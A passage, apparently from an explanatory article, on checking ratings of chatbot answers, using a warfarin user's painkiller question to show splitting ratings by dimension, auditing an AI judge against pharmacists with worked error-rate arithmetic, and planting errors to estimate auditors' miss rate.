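Official assistance avoids some of these problems because the developer knows who received help and controls what they see. The developer can show raters quotes without a verdict and keep an unassisted group for comparison. But official assistance can't stop raters from deliberately giving bad ratings. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about choosing answers at random or purposely picking the worst one.

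### Dividing up a medical answer

Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot which painkiller to use for a sore back. The chatbot recommends acetaminophen, gives a daily limit, and warns against ibuprofen because it raises the risk of bleeding. A developer following Coyne's advice to split ratings by dimension could ask four questions about the answer.

| Part of the rating | Question | Who judges | How to check the judgment |
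|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are the warning and the daily limit correct? | An AI judge with medical sources, and a pharmacist when it is unsure | Pharmacists audit a random sample |
| Clarity | Do patients understand what to take and what to avoid? | People who take warfarin and have no medical training | Ask them to explain the advice in their own words |
| Acceptable risk | How high must the risk be before the chatbot should only refer people to a doctor? | A representative panel that has seen the best available risk estimates | Ask again later and with different estimates |
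| Outcome | Did the pain ease, and did anyone bleed? | Patients, with medical records for rare harms | Compare them with similar patients who got different advice |

The developer should require accuracy and use clarity to choose between accurate answers, rather than average these judgments. A clear explanation of a dangerous dose is worse than a confusing one because more people will follow it. The panel needs to set the acceptable level of risk only occasionally, and an AI judge can then apply it to individual answers. Outcomes arrive too late to help decide whether to approve the first answers, but they can reveal mistakes in the risk estimates.

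Now suppose the AI judge has ruled on the accuracy of thousands of such answers. The developer picks 400 of its verdicts at random and has pharmacists judge the same answers without seeing what the AI decided. They disagree with it on 20, so the estimated error rate is 20/400, or 5%. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 0.021

or about 2 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 3% to 7%. This range covers only the luck of which answers were in the sample, and assumes that the pharmacists are always right. If they aren't, the same 20 disagreements can mean something quite different.

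| How the pharmacists judge | AI judge's likely error rate |
|---|---|
| They are always right | 5% |
| They are wrong on 3% of answers, independently of the AI | About 2% |
| They copy 30% of their verdicts from the same AI and are right on the rest | About 7% |
| They make half of the AI's mistakes and no others | 10% |

Auditing 1,600 verdicts would halve the margin of error but would not help the developer choose between these rows. Checking the 20 disputed answers against medical sources would show how often the AI was at fault. But any mistakes that the AI and the pharmacists share are among the other 380 answers, where no disagreement reveals them.

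The developer could estimate how many errors the pharmacists miss by planting some, a method Leike recommends when nobody has the correct verdicts. The developer could change the daily limit in 50 correct answers and mix the altered answers in with the rest. If the pharmacists caught 40 of the 50, they would probably miss about a fifth of similar real errors. Leike warns that natural-looking errors are hard to write, and pharmacists who catch a crude mistake in a dose may still miss one that a capable model would make.
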